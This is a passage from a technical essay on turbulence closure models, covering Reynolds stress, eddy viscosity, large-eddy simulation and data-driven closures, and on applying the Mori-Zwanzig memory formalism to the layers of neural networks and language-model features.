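For example, suppose the wind near the ground averages 10 m/s. Half the time the air rises at 0.5 m/s with a forward speed of 9 m/s, and half the time it sinks at 0.5 m/s with a forward speed of 11 m/s. The vertical and forward fluctuations each average to zero, but their product is always −0.5 m²/s². The sinking air carries more forward momentum than the rising air that replaces it, which slows the wind aloft. If the rising air were the faster half instead, the mean wind would be the same but the stress would be +0.5 m²/s², so the mean flow alone does not determine the stress.

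The stress is symmetric in $i$ and $j$, so it has six independent components. That leaves four equations for ten unknowns: three mean velocities, the mean pressure and the six stresses.

### Why one more equation does not help

The Reynolds stress has its own equation. To get it, we subtract the mean equation from the original one, multiply the result by another fluctuation, and average again. Writing $R_{ij}$ for $\langle u_i' u_j' \rangle$, this gives

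$$\frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial t} + U_k\frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = -R_{ik}\frac{\partial U_j}{\partial x_k} - R_{jk}\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_k} - \frac{\partial \langle u_i' u_j' u_k'\rangle}{\partial x_k} + \text{pressure and friction terms}.$$

The first two terms on the right need no modelling, since they contain only the stress and the mean flow. The third contains averages of three fluctuations, which have ten independent components. An equation for those averages contains averages of four fluctuations, and so on without end. The pressure and friction terms add more unknown averages.

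The equation $d\varphi/dt = -\varphi^2$ from the earlier sections shows the same thing with a single variable. Splitting $\varphi$ into a mean and a fluctuation gives

$$\frac{d\langle\varphi\rangle}{dt} = -\langle\varphi\rangle^2 - \langle\varphi'^2\rangle, \qquad \frac{d\langle\varphi'^2\rangle}{dt} = -4\langle\varphi\rangle\langle\varphi'^2\rangle - 2\langle\varphi'^3\rangle.$$

If $\varphi$ starts anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, its mean is 1/2 and its mean squared fluctuation is 1/12. The mean initially falls at a rate of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, whereas ignoring the fluctuations would give 1/4. The triple average starts at zero by symmetry but does not stay there, because large values of $\varphi$ fall faster than small ones and make the distribution lopsided. By time 1, the triple term is already 11% as large as the term next to it, so dropping it would introduce an error.

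Each individual $\varphi$ obeys a closed equation throughout. Here the closure problem comes entirely from averaging a nonlinear equation.

### Eddy viscosity and the k-epsilon model

Molecules that wander between fast and slow layers of a fluid carry momentum with them, and this is what produces ordinary viscosity. In 1877, before Reynolds had derived the stress, Joseph Boussinesq suggested that turbulent eddies act in much the same way. In modern notation his assumption is

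$$-\langle u_i' u_j' \rangle = \nu_t\left(\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j} + \frac{\partial U_j}{\partial x_i}\right) - \tfrac23 k\,\delta_{ij},$$

where $\nu_t$ is the eddy viscosity, $k = \tfrac12\langle u_i' u_i'\rangle$ is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per kilogram, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The term with $k$ acts like extra pressure. The assumption replaces six unknown stresses with $\nu_t$ and that pressure-like term. In the language of the previous section, it puts the whole effect of the unresolved motion into the present, as one can do with a memory kernel that dies away quickly.

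Unlike ordinary viscosity, $\nu_t$ is not a property of the fluid and varies from place to place. The k-epsilon model, a standard tool of engineers since the 1970s, computes it from $k$ and from $\varepsilon$, the rate at which friction turns the energy of the fluctuations into heat. The only combination of the two with the units of viscosity is $k^2/\varepsilon$, so

$$\nu_t = 0.09\,\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon},$$

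where the constant comes from experiments. With $k$ = 1 m²/s² and $\varepsilon$ = 10 m²/s³, the eddy viscosity is 0.009 m²/s, about 600 times the viscosity of air.

The model also needs equations for $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Let $S_{ij}$ be half the bracket in Boussinesq's formula, and let $S = \sqrt{2S_{ij}S_{ij}}$ measure how fast the mean flow deforms the fluid. For an observer moving with the mean flow,

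$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \nu_t S^2 - \varepsilon + \text{spreading}, \qquad \frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = 1.44\,\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\nu_t S^2 - 1.92\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{k} + \text{spreading}.$$

The first equation follows from Navier-Stokes, except for the eddy viscosity and a guess about how turbulence spreads its own energy. The second is largely the first multiplied by $\varepsilon/k$, with constants fitted to experiments. For instance, the constant 1.92 makes $k$ eventually fall as $t^{-1.09}$ when nothing stirs the flow.

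Because $k$ and $\varepsilon$ have their own equations, they carry information about the flow's past, just as the extra variable $m$ did when it replaced a memory kernel in the previous section. Models that use more computation solve an equation for every component of $R_{ij}$, with formulas for the triple averages and the other unknown terms.

### The energy cascade

Stirring a fluid creates large eddies. These break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until the eddies are so small that friction turns their motion into heat. Between the size at which energy enters and the size at which friction removes it, energy passes down at the same rate $\varepsilon$ at every size. In 1941 Andrei Kolmogorov argued that the typical velocity of an eddy in this range can depend only on $\varepsilon$ and its size $r$. The units then force the velocity to be about $(\varepsilon r)^{1/3}$, and the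 turnover time, $r$ divided by the velocity, to be about $\varepsilon^{-1/3}r^{2/3}$. With $\varepsilon$ = 10 m²/s³, as above:

| Eddy size | Velocity | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 m/s | 0.1 s |
| 1 cm | 0.46 m/s | 0.022 s |
| 1 mm | 0.22 m/s | 0.0046 s |

Friction dominates the motion of eddies smaller than about $(\nu^3/\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, which is 0.14 mm in air. A simulation that resolves every eddy in a cube 10 cm across therefore needs roughly 400 million grid points.

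Kolmogorov's formulas do not depend on what stirred the fluid. If small eddies depend only on $\varepsilon$, a closure fitted to one flow has a good chance of working in another. This universality is only partial because energy moves down the cascade in bursts, a property called intermittency. The bursts make extreme fluctuations more common at small sizes than Kolmogorov's argument implies.

The table also shows that turbulence lacks the scale separation that would justify dropping the memory. An eddy half the size of the smallest resolved one takes 63% as long to turn over, wherever the modeller puts the boundary.

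In two dimensions, energy instead cascades mainly towards larger eddies, while enstrophy moves towards smaller ones. Enstrophy is half the square of the vorticity, a measure of local rotation. Researchers use two-dimensional turbulence as a simplified model of the large-scale atmosphere and ocean.

### Large-eddy simulation

Instead of averaging over all fluctuations, a large-eddy simulation computes the large eddies and models only the small ones. It smooths the velocity over a width $\Delta$, usually one or two grid spacings. Writing the smoothed velocity as $\bar u_i$, the term that needs a closure is the subgrid stress

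$$\tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i u_j} - \bar u_i \bar u_j.$$

In 1963 Joseph Smagorinsky closed this with an eddy viscosity that depends only on the grid and the resolved flow:

$$\nu_t = (C_s\Delta)^2\,|\bar S|,$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the deformation rate $S$ computed from $\bar u_i$. Douglas Lilly used the cascade to estimate $C_s$ at about 0.17. The closure has to remove energy at the rate at which the cascade delivers it, so $\nu_t|\bar S|^2 = \varepsilon$. For the flow in the table with $\Delta$ = 1 cm, this gives an eddy viscosity of 0.00044 m²/s, about 29 times that of air. The k-epsilon value was 600 times because that model has to represent all the eddies, while this one represents only those below 1 cm.

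Ugliotti, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model*, point out that smoothing with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) filter can in principle be undone, so the smoothed velocity still determines the stress. Information is lost when a computer stores the smoothed velocity on a coarse grid. The three overlapping features showed the same difference between scrambling information and losing it.

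### Where eddy viscosity fails

If the shear in a flow suddenly stops, Boussinesq's formula makes the shear stress vanish at once. Real eddies keep their shape and orientation for roughly their turnover time $k/\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 s in the example. In the k-epsilon model, the strength of the turbulence depends on the flow's history, but the direction of the stress still depends only on the present mean flow.

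*AI Meets Turbulence Modeling* (2026) gives a Mori-Zwanzig equation for the stress itself and uses the ratio $Sk/\varepsilon$ to measure how much history matters. When the ratio is far below 1, the fluctuations lose their correlations before the mean flow can organise them, and the memory term reduces to an instantaneous response. By the k-epsilon formulas, the ratio is not this small in ordinary shear flows. Where turbulence gains energy from the mean flow as fast as it loses it to heat, $\nu_t S^2 = \varepsilon$, so $0.09\,(Sk/\varepsilon)^2 = 1$ and the ratio is 3.3.

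Boussinesq's formula can also misjudge how the strength of fluctuations varies with direction. In a wind whose speed changes only with height, it predicts equally strong fluctuations in all three directions, but the fluctuations along the wind are actually the strongest. Ugliotti and colleagues argue that no model that describes the small scales only with scalar variables can get the energy transfer right, because the transfer depends on how small structures line up with the directions in which the large flow stretches and contracts.

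An ordinary eddy viscosity also moves energy only from the resolved flow to the unresolved scales. The resolved flow loses energy to these scales at the rate $-\tau_{ij}\bar S_{ij}$. With an eddy viscosity this equals $\nu_t|\bar S|^2$, which can't be negative as long as $\nu_t$ is positive. In real flows, small eddies return energy to large ones at many places and times. This return, called backscatter, is especially strong in two dimensions. Some closures can represent it, but modellers often set it to zero to keep the simulation stable.

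Because turbulence is intermittent, a closure tuned to remove the right amount of energy on average can still suppress the strongest events. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, found this in two-dimensional simulations, where eddy-viscosity closures failed to reproduce the rare regions of very high vorticity that represent extreme weather.

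### Matching the stress is not enough

One can test a closure in two ways. An a priori test computes the true stress from a fully resolved simulation and compares it with the closure's output. An a posteriori test runs a coarse simulation with the closure and checks whether the resulting flow has the right statistics.

The gradient model is the best-documented case of a closure that passes the first test and fails the second. It assumes that velocity varies linearly across the smoothing width, which gives

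$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial \bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial \bar u_j}{\partial x_k}.$$

($\Delta^2/12$ is the mean squared distance of points in an interval of length $\Delta$ from its centre.) The stress this formula predicts has a correlation above 0.9 with the true stress. In 2020, Zanna and Bolton found nearly the same formula by using a regression algorithm to search for equations in simulated ocean data. But their coarse simulation was unstable unless they weakened the predicted stress. Jakhar and colleagues also report that the gradient model was unstable in all four of their two-dimensional flows at every grid resolution.

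In two dimensions, the gradient model transfers no energy between resolved and unresolved scales. If a flow stretches at rate $s$ in one direction and contracts at rate $s$ in the other, the formula squares both rates and gives a stress of $\Delta^2 s^2/12$ in both directions. Equal stress in all directions is pressure, which does no work on an incompressible fluid. The transfer is also zero when the flow rotates as well. The simulation therefore lacks the energy transfer that the closure was supposed to provide, even though nearly all of the stress is correct.

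Ugliotti and colleagues identified the missing part by splitting the stress into three. The parts come from interactions among resolved scales, between resolved and unresolved scales, and among unresolved scales. The first part makes up most of the stress when $\Delta$ is small but contributes almost nothing to the net energy transfer, most of which comes from the second. So a model's stress can correlate highly with the true stress and still lack the part that matters for the simulation.

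Eddy-viscosity closures, by contrast, have a correlation below 0.5 with the true stress, but they give stable simulations because they reliably remove energy.

A closure with small errors on reference data can still fail when it runs in a simulation. *A posteriori closure of turbulence models* (Freitas, Um and colleagues, 2026) describes how these errors accumulate and push the simulated flow into states that were rare or absent in the training data, where the closure is less accurate. The paper compares this to a language model that drifts as it generates text from its own output. Its proposed remedy is to train the closure inside the running simulation.

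### Closures learned from data

Jakhar and colleagues repeated the equation search with a library of 930 candidate terms and 100 snapshots per flow. When they scored candidates only by how well they matched the stress, they got the gradient model again. When they also required the right energy transfer in both directions, the search added one term:

$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial \bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial \bar u_j}{\partial x_k} + \frac{\Delta^4}{288}\,\frac{\partial^2 \bar u_i}{\partial x_k \partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2 \bar u_j}{\partial x_k \partial x_l}.$$

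The new term is the next one in the Taylor expansion behind the gradient model, so someone could have derived it by hand decades ago. The formula has no fitted constants. Its correlation with the true stress is about 0.99, and it reproduces about 62% of the energy transfer, including backscatter. Simulations with it were stable as long as the grid captured more than 80% of the enstrophy, and they matched the tails of the vorticity distribution.

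Ugliotti and colleagues found the same two terms with a different search method, but in their tests the formula underestimated the mean energy transfer by as much as 50%, and without added damping it became unstable in more turbulent flows. They think the formula looked better in earlier tests largely because ordinary viscosity still dissipated most of the energy at the grid scale.

They then searched for a third term and found nothing reliable. They took this as evidence that the resolved velocity does not contain the missing information, so they made the remainder $R_{ij}$ a variable in its own right. The search found an equation for it:

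$$\frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial t} + \bar u_k \frac{\partial R_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = R_{ik}\frac{\partial \bar u_j}{\partial x_k} + R_{jk}\frac{\partial \bar u_i}{\partial x_k} + \nu\nabla^2 R_{ij} - \alpha I R_{ij}.$$

Here $I$ is the overall size of the resolved velocity gradient, and $\alpha$ was between 0.1 and 0.25 depending on the flow. The flow carries the remainder along and deforms it, viscosity smooths it, and the last term makes it decay. The group had to supply the trace of $R_{ij}$ from a separate formula and add artificial damping at the smallest scales. On a 256 × 256 grid, their simulation of decaying turbulence stayed strongly correlated with an 8192 × 8192 reference for about 250 turnover times, while the other closures had lost all correlation by about 80 turnover times.

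Some groups now use language models to choose the formula. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD*, had agents running on GPT-5-mini propose closures, write the code and train the parameters inside the simulation. For two-dimensional turbulence on a 64 × 64 grid, the error in the energy spectrum was 9.5 without a closure. The best analytical closure, Smagorinsky's formula with $C_s$ = 0.154, reduced it to 0.66. A separate run produced a quite different formula, mostly a constant eddy viscosity with a correction, which had an error of 0.71. That difference is smaller than the random variation between runs, so the two closures could be distinguished by their distributions of vorticity gradients but not by their energy spectra. A neural network with 15,000 parameters had a larger error than either, 1.96.

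### Shell models and the noise term

Testing closures for rare events takes enormous amounts of data, so some researchers use shell models, which represent all the motion at one size by a single complex number. Each shell covers eddies half the size of those in the shell before it and interacts only with the two nearest shells on each side. If the simulation stops at some shell, the closure has to supply only the values of the next two.

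Freitas and colleagues used a 40-shell model with a Reynolds number (the ratio of a flow's inertia to its friction) of about $10^{12}$, far beyond what a full simulation can reach. They kept shells 0 to 14 and trained a neural network with seven hidden layers to predict shells 15 and 16 from shells 12 to 14. During training, they ran the network inside the solver for 100 steps at a time. The resulting model was stable and matched the average powers of the shell velocities up to the sixth.

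The closure did worse on the relation between resolved and unresolved shells. In the full model, the ratio of neighbouring shell velocities has the same distribution at every size in the middle of the cascade. With the closure, this symmetry broke down near the cutoff. Neither larger networks nor including the missing shells in the training objective helped. The group suspects that the closure needs memory and noise, since it uses only present values, but they did not test this.

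Domingues Lemos and Santos (2025), in *Statistical machine learning tools for probabilistic closures of turbulence models*, build the symmetry in from the start by rescaling time and velocity by a local turnover time. The statistics then look the same whichever shell they take as the reference, so one closure can serve any cutoff in that range. Their closures generate the missing shells at random but do not condition on the system's past, because their methods had difficulty learning such conditional probabilities.

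Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026) tested the noise term more directly in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence*. They measured how fast uncertainty grows when many simulations start from the same resolved state. In the full shell model, a tiny disturbance at the smallest scales reaches the largest scales within one turnover time of the largest eddies. The group added random forcing to a learned closure and compared 1,024 runs from each of 256 starting states. The spread between runs grew at nearly the right rate, with a modest delay. When they kept the same network but switched the noise off after the first step, the spread grew much too late. A closure can therefore have good average statistics and still greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its forecasts.

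### What adding memory gained

The clearest evidence that memory helps comes from tracers, particles small enough to follow the flow. In *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows*, de Wit, Gabbana and colleagues (2025) tracked a particle's acceleration and the velocity gradient around it. They fitted a Markov term first, then fitted each memory term to the error left by the earlier terms. They trained on 5 million trajectories, with predictions no longer than half a Kolmogorov time (the turnover time of the smallest eddies). In runs more than a hundred times longer than those predictions, the model's mean squared acceleration was within 2% of the true value, and the mean fourth power of acceleration was within 14%.

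For comparison, they trained a model with the same architecture and number of weights that took only present values as input. It reproduced the distribution of accelerations less well and got their correlations over time wrong. Making it larger barely helped, so the benefit came from the past values and not from extra capacity.

Freitas, de Wit and colleagues (2026), in *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks*, extended the method to thousands of particles at once. Their model predicts the acceleration of particle $i$ at step $n$ as

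$$a_i^n = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Omega^{(k)}\big(G^{\,n-ks},\, v^{\,n-ks}\big)_i,$$

where $G$ is a graph linking each particle to its neighbours, $v$ the list of velocities, $s$ the interval between memory terms and each $\Omega^{(k)}$ a separate neural network. The term with $k = 0$ is the Markov term. The full model has $K = 5$ and about 10 million parameters, and it looks back only a quarter of a Kolmogorov time. Like the single-particle model, it leaves out the noise term.

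Without memory, the graph network strongly underestimated the chance of extreme accelerations. Three memory terms recovered part of the missing tail, and five brought it close to the full simulation over several powers of ten in probability. Memory also improved the statistics of how pairs of particles separate, though the full model slightly overestimated how many pairs fly apart very quickly. Each memory term adds its own network, so the single-particle control is needed to separate the effect of memory from that of model size.

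A model needs less memory when its inputs describe more of the flow. The single-particle model needed the velocity gradient as an input, because one trajectory contains little information about the surrounding flow. The graph network gets that information from neighbouring particles. Freitas and colleagues note that a model that resolved the whole flow would need no memory, while one that followed a single particle with only local information would need an extremely long history.

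In two-dimensional turbulence, Jakhar and colleagues included memory terms, motivated by the Mori-Zwanzig formalism, among their 930 candidates. Their search never selected one, and they conclude that their closure does not need memory. But these terms were present rates of change of resolved quantities, which capture only the very recent past. The extra variable $R_{ij}$ of Ugliotti and colleagues acts as a longer memory because it accumulates the effects of the resolved flow, which then decay at the rate $\alpha I$. Adding it improved the simulations considerably. However, Ugliotti and colleagues did not compare it with a memoryless model of equal complexity, so part of the improvement could come from having another variable.

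Modellers also have to decide how much history a closure should use. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) treats this as a sequence-modelling problem and uses Mamba, an architecture that compresses the past into a running internal state. The paper still lists it as an open challenge to capture memory without fixing the history length in advance, while keeping training and simulation computationally efficient.

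## What does the Mori-Zwanzig equation say about a layered network?

A network with fixed weights gets from one layer to the next by a known rule, so the elimination that turned $y$ into memory and noise works for layers too. Daniele Venturi and Xiantao Li carried it out in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, first posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. They write a network as

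$$X_{n+1} = F_n(X_n) + \xi_n,$$

where $X_n$ is the list of activations at layer $n$, $F_n$ is what the layer computes, and $\xi_n$ is random noise that an experimenter may add to the activations. This added noise is separate from the noise term of the Mori-Zwanzig equation, which can appear even when $\xi_n$ is zero.

### The equation for layers

As in the general derivation, the trick is to follow functions of the state instead of the state itself. Suppose the network has $L$ layers and $u$ is some output of interest, computed from the last layer's activations. Venturi and Li follow

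$$q_n(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(X_L)\;\big|\;X_{L-n} = x\,\big],$$

the expected output given the activations $n$ layers before the end. Without added noise, $q_n$ is simply the part of the network that remains to be run. So $q_0$ is the readout from the last layer, $q_1$ is the last layer followed by the readout, and $q_L$ is the whole network as a function of its input. The index runs from the output back to the input. They also derive an equation for the probability density of the activations, which runs the other way, from input to output.

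Both quantities obey an equation of the form $g_{n+1} = R_n g_n$ with a linear operator $R_n$. For $q_n$ without added noise, $R_n$ substitutes the formula of one more layer, as the Koopman operator does for one more step of time. Now choose a projection $P_n$ for each layer, let $Q_n = 1 - P_n$, and split $g_n$ into its two parts:

$$g_{n+1} = R_n P_n g_n + R_n Q_n g_n, \qquad Q_{n+1}g_{n+1} = Q_{n+1}R_n P_n g_n + Q_{n+1}R_n Q_n g_n.$$

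The second equation plays the part of the equation for $y$. At each layer the unresolved part receives something from the resolved part and passes on some of what it already had. Solving it back to the start and substituting the result into the first equation gives

$$g_{n+1} = \underbrace{R_n P_n g_n}_{\text{Markov}} + \underbrace{R_n \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \Phi(n,m)\, P_m g_m}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{R_n\, \Phi(n,0)\, Q_0 g_0}_{\text{noise}},$$

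$$\Phi(n,m) = Q_n R_{n-1}\, Q_{n-1} R_{n-2} \cdots Q_{m+1} R_m.$$

The operator $\Phi$ is the discrete form of the orthogonal dynamics. It repeatedly takes a step and then removes everything the resolved variables can express.

Unlike in the earlier examples, each layer has its own weights, so the memory depends on both layers involved and not just on the distance between them. Instead of one kernel $K(s)$, a network with 32 layers has 496 separate memory operators, one for each pair of layers more than one step apart. The distribution of activations can also change from layer to layer. When it does, the fluctuation-dissipation relation no longer ties the memory to the noise, because that relation needs an invariant distribution.

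### What the projection leaves out

In their worked example, Venturi and Li use a network whose layers apply tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Their projection keeps the constant function and the $N$ activations themselves. Applied to any function of the activations, it returns the closest straight-line approximation,

$$Pf = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_N x_N,$$

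with closeness averaged evenly over the cube of possible activations. Every neuron in the layer counts as resolved. What the projection leaves out is the nonlinear part of the function, so this is the kind of memory that arises when no variable is missing.

In a network with two hidden layers, for example, the first layer computes $\tanh(W_0x + b_0)$, and the rest of the network applies $q_1(x) = \alpha\cdot\tanh(W_1 x + b_1)$ to those activations. The Markov term replaces $q_1$ with its linear approximation $Pq_1$. The memory term is the correction $q_1 - Pq_1$, evaluated at the first layer's activations. The noise term is zero because the readout $q_0 = \alpha\cdot x$ is already linear.

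Dropping the memory term therefore merges the second layer into the readout. For one input and 20 neurons per layer, this shrinks the network from 480 parameters to 61. Venturi and Li remark that a network without memory is essentially a one-layer network. So in their formulation, a small memory term means that the extra layers added little to what a simple readout could do. A language model that needs its depth should have a large memory term, at least with a projection this simple.

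The algebra is not specific to neurons. The function $u$ could be the reading of one learned feature, with that feature's layer treated as the last, and $P_n$ could keep only functions of a dictionary's features. The reconstruction residual would then be unresolved, which would bring the formalism much closer to the comparison with water molecules. None of Venturi and Li's numerical results transfer to this case.

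### When the memory fades

Their main results concern the operator $Q_{n+1}G_n$, where $G_n$ is the version of $R_n$ that acts on $q_n$. An operator is a contraction if it makes every function smaller by at least some fixed factor. If $\|Q_{n+1}G_n\|^2 \le \kappa < 1$ at every layer, then

$$\|\Phi(n,0)\|^2 \le \kappa^n,$$

and the memory fades exponentially with the number of layers, just as the weights in the example with $x$ and $y$ halve at every step.

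Enough added noise guarantees a contraction whatever the weights are. Venturi and Li work this out for noise spread evenly between $-b_n$ and $b_n$ on each neuron. With 100 neurons per layer, $b_0 \approx 0.55$ is enough to get $\kappa = 10^{-4}$ at the first layer. But each layer's noise has to cover the range of the previous layer's noisy output, so the requirement grows with depth. In very wide layers it approaches

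$$b_n = \tfrac12 + n.$$

The tenth layer has $n = 9$ and needs noise of amplitude 9.5, while the signal stays between −1 and 1. Adding that much noise would be impractical in a language model.

Even this result depends partly on the theorem's measure of a function's size, the integral of its square over the range of the activations. The added noise widens that range from layer to layer, so the same function has a much smaller measured size at an earlier layer than at a later one. With an average over the range instead of an integral, the same bound for 100 neurons requires noise of amplitude about 144.

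For an ordinary network without added noise, Venturi and Li say that the memory term is not guaranteed to be small if the weights are left free during training, but they show that it can be forced to be small. They trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons to fit a wavy function of one variable, and capped the weights of the second layer at 0.1. The part of $q_1$ that the projection missed was then $7.5\times10^{-4}$ times the size of $q_0$.

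The cap does most of the work here. A single neuron is enough to see it. Take $q_0 = x$ and $q_1 = \tanh(wx)$, and compare the nonlinear remainder $q_1 - Pq_1$ with each of them:

| Weight $w$ | Remainder relative to $q_0$ | Remainder relative to $q_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00009 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

With a small weight, tanh stays on the nearly straight part of its curve, so the memory term contains almost nothing. Dividing by $q_0$ also makes the result look better than it is, because small weights shrink all of $q_1$. The ratio of $7.5\times10^{-4}$ applies to only one function, whereas a contraction has to shrink every function. The example confirms that the algebra works, but it provides almost no evidence about networks trained for performance.

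### What a skip connection does to memory

The bounds also assume that each layer's output, before any added noise, lies in a fixed box. That rules out the residual stream, where a layer adds its output to a running total. To see what difference the addition makes, go back to the two-variable example and change a single number, so that $y$ keeps all of its value at each step instead of half:

$$x(n+1) = 0.9\,x(n) + 0.2\,y(n), \qquad y(n+1) = 0.1\,x(n) + y(n).$$

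Eliminating $y$ now gives

$$x(n+1) = 0.9\,x(n) + 0.02\,\big[x(n-1) + x(n-2) + \dots + x(0)\big] + 0.2\,y(0).$$

The memory weights stay at 0.02 indefinitely, and the noise term never fades. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, $x$ first falls to about 0.76 and then grows by nearly 10% per step, reaching 7.0 after 32 steps. The Markov term alone gives 0.03 at that step. Adding the five most recent memory terms still doesn't reproduce the growth, and the approximation levels off at 0.77.

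The same thing happens in any residual stream unless the layers act against it. For a linear layer $h_{n+1} = (1 + A_n)h_n$, one step of the orthogonal dynamics multiplies the unresolved component by

$$Q(1 + A_n)Q = Q + QA_nQ.$$

The standalone $Q$ is the skip connection, which copies the unresolved component forward unchanged. That component shrinks only if the layer writes something that partly cancels it. So the part of a residual stream that a dictionary misses changes slowly by default, unlike the water molecules around a pollen grain, and it can still influence a feature twenty layers later.

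A physicist who discovered that an unresolved variable was slow would normally promote it to a resolved one. In a network this is easy, since the researcher can read the entire vector $h_n$ at any layer. As in the original example, two successive values of $x$ also determine $y$, which gives

$$x(n+1) = 1.9\,x(n) - 0.88\,x(n-1).$$

So an endless memory kernel does not mean that a good predictor needs an endless record of the past.

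### Estimating memory from feature activations

We can't compute the exact operators for a trained model in practice, but we can estimate them by regression. *Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig* (2023) uses the modeller's choice of statistical regression, linear or nonlinear, as the projection operator. It applies this method to a flow on the verge of turbulence, where the resolved variables are the pressures at a few sensors on a surface. A researcher who tracks a few dozen features out of thousands similarly observes only a small part of the system.

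One would first run the model on a large amount of text and record the feature values $f_n$ at every layer, keeping some documents aside for testing. One would then fit a map from $f_n$ to $f_{n+1}$, which is the Markov term, add $f_{n-1}$, $f_{n-2}$ and so on as inputs, and measure how much the prediction improves on the test documents. Finally, one would give the fitted map the true features at the starting layers only and let it run forward over several layers on its own predictions. This last step is included because some turbulence closures passed an a priori test and then blew up in a simulation.

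How one adds the earlier layers matters more than it might seem. Take the skip-connection example, with $x(0)$ and $y(0)$ uncorrelated and equally spread out, and predict $x(2)$:

| Method | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| $x(1)$ only | 4.4% |
| $x(1)$ first, then $x(0)$ fitted to the error | 4.2% |
| $x(1)$ and $x(0)$ fitted together | 0 |

The middle row shows the sequential method that Freitas and colleagues use for tracer particles, and it corresponds to Mori's memory term. In Mori's equation, nearly all of the error goes into the noise, because it comes from $y(0)$, which is uncorrelated with $x(0)$. The joint fit recovers $y(0)$ from the two values of $x$, so it has no error left. Fitting in sequence is the way to get Mori's kernel, but a joint fit is better for testing whether the present features are enough. A report of "a small gain from memory" therefore means little unless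 the fitting method is given.

*Kernel-based Prediction of Non-Markovian Time Series* (2020) points out that, with Zwanzig's projection, the equation without its noise term gives exactly the regression of a later state on the initial one. Regressing the features at layer $n+k$ directly on those at layer $n$ therefore provides a benchmark for running the step-by-step model forward. In the example, a direct regression of $x(3)$ on $x(0)$ gives the coefficient 0.785, while applying the Markov term three times gives 0.729 because it leaves out the memory.

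A dictionary with 16 features per dimension, like those of Kaneko and colleagues, has 65,536 features per layer in a transformer with 4,096 dimensions, so a full linear map between two layers has 4.3 billion coefficients. A real test would have to use a limited set of target features and a short list of candidate inputs for each.

The other problem is that attention brings in information from other tokens. The features at one token therefore do not determine the next layer at that token, even if the dictionary is perfect, and an earlier layer may improve the prediction only because it contains information about the other tokens. The cleanest way to avoid this is to test the feed-forward block alone, since its output at a token depends only on that token's vector.

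### Gains that are not memory

A better prediction from earlier layers can have causes that have nothing to do with influence passing through unresolved variables.

Omitted nonlinearity, which already produced memory for the single variable $\varphi$, is the most likely source of memory in a layered network. Suppose each layer squares its input, and the first value is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so that three successive layers hold $x$, $x^2$ and $x^4$. The middle value determines the last one exactly. But a straight-line fit of $x^4$ to $x^2$ leaves 8.2% of the variance unexplained, and adding $x$ from the earlier layer to the fit cuts this to 2.0%.

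The control is again to add nonlinear functions of the present features before adding the earlier layer. In the example, adding the square of the middle value brings the error to zero and leaves nothing for the earlier layer to explain. *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* (2016) describes projections onto a finite set of functions as approximations to the full conditional expectation, so enlarging the set moves the regression from Mori's projection towards Zwanzig's. One can't add every possible function, since 4,096 activations have 8.4 million squares and pairwise products alone.

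But a network researcher has an advantage over turbulence modellers, because the network's exact nonlinear rule is available. They can rebuild the activations from the features, run the model's own layer on them, and read off the resulting features. Any remaining error comes from the reconstruction residual, and the researcher can check whether earlier features predict that error.

Redundant copies of a feature can also be mistaken for memory. The residual stream carries many features forward almost unchanged, so the dictionaries at two neighbouring layers often provide two readings of the same quantity, and averaging them reduces the error. If the true value has variance 1 and each reading has an independent error of variance 0.1, one reading leaves 9.1% of the variance unexplained and two leave 4.8%. A second dictionary, trained on the *current* layer from a different random start, can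 test for this effect. If its readings help as much as those from the earlier layer, the gain comes from having a second measurement and is not evidence of memory. Cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can write to several later layers, would also remove many of the copies.

Correlated features are the hardest to rule out by regression. A feature for French text and a feature for Paris will often be active together. If the tracked features at layer $n$ leave out Paris, the French feature from layer $n-1$ can stand in for it without having affected anything. The test here is an intervention:

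1. Change the value of one feature at layer $n-1$ and run the model to layer $n$.
2. Set all the resolved features at layer $n$ back to their original values, but leave the change in the unresolved part.
3. Run layer $n+1$ and see whether the target feature has moved.

If it has, the influence must have passed through the unresolved part. This amounts to running the orthogonal dynamics manually, which nobody can do with water molecules. But the altered vector may be unlike any that real text produces, and the layer may respond in ways it normally wouldn't.

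### Existing measurements across depth

The closest thing to a direct test of memory between layers comes from Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*. They assume that information flow is nearly Markov, meaning that once layer $n+1$ is known, layer $n$ adds little about layer $n+2$. They can't estimate this quantity directly in such large models, so they use centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. Writing $C$ for this score, their test statistic is

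$$r_n = \big|\,C(n, n+2) - C(n, n+1)\,C(n+1, n+2)\,\big|.$$

The average of $r_n$ on paragraphs from Wikipedia was between 0.002 and 0.025 in eight models from the Llama and Qwen families, below the threshold of 0.03.

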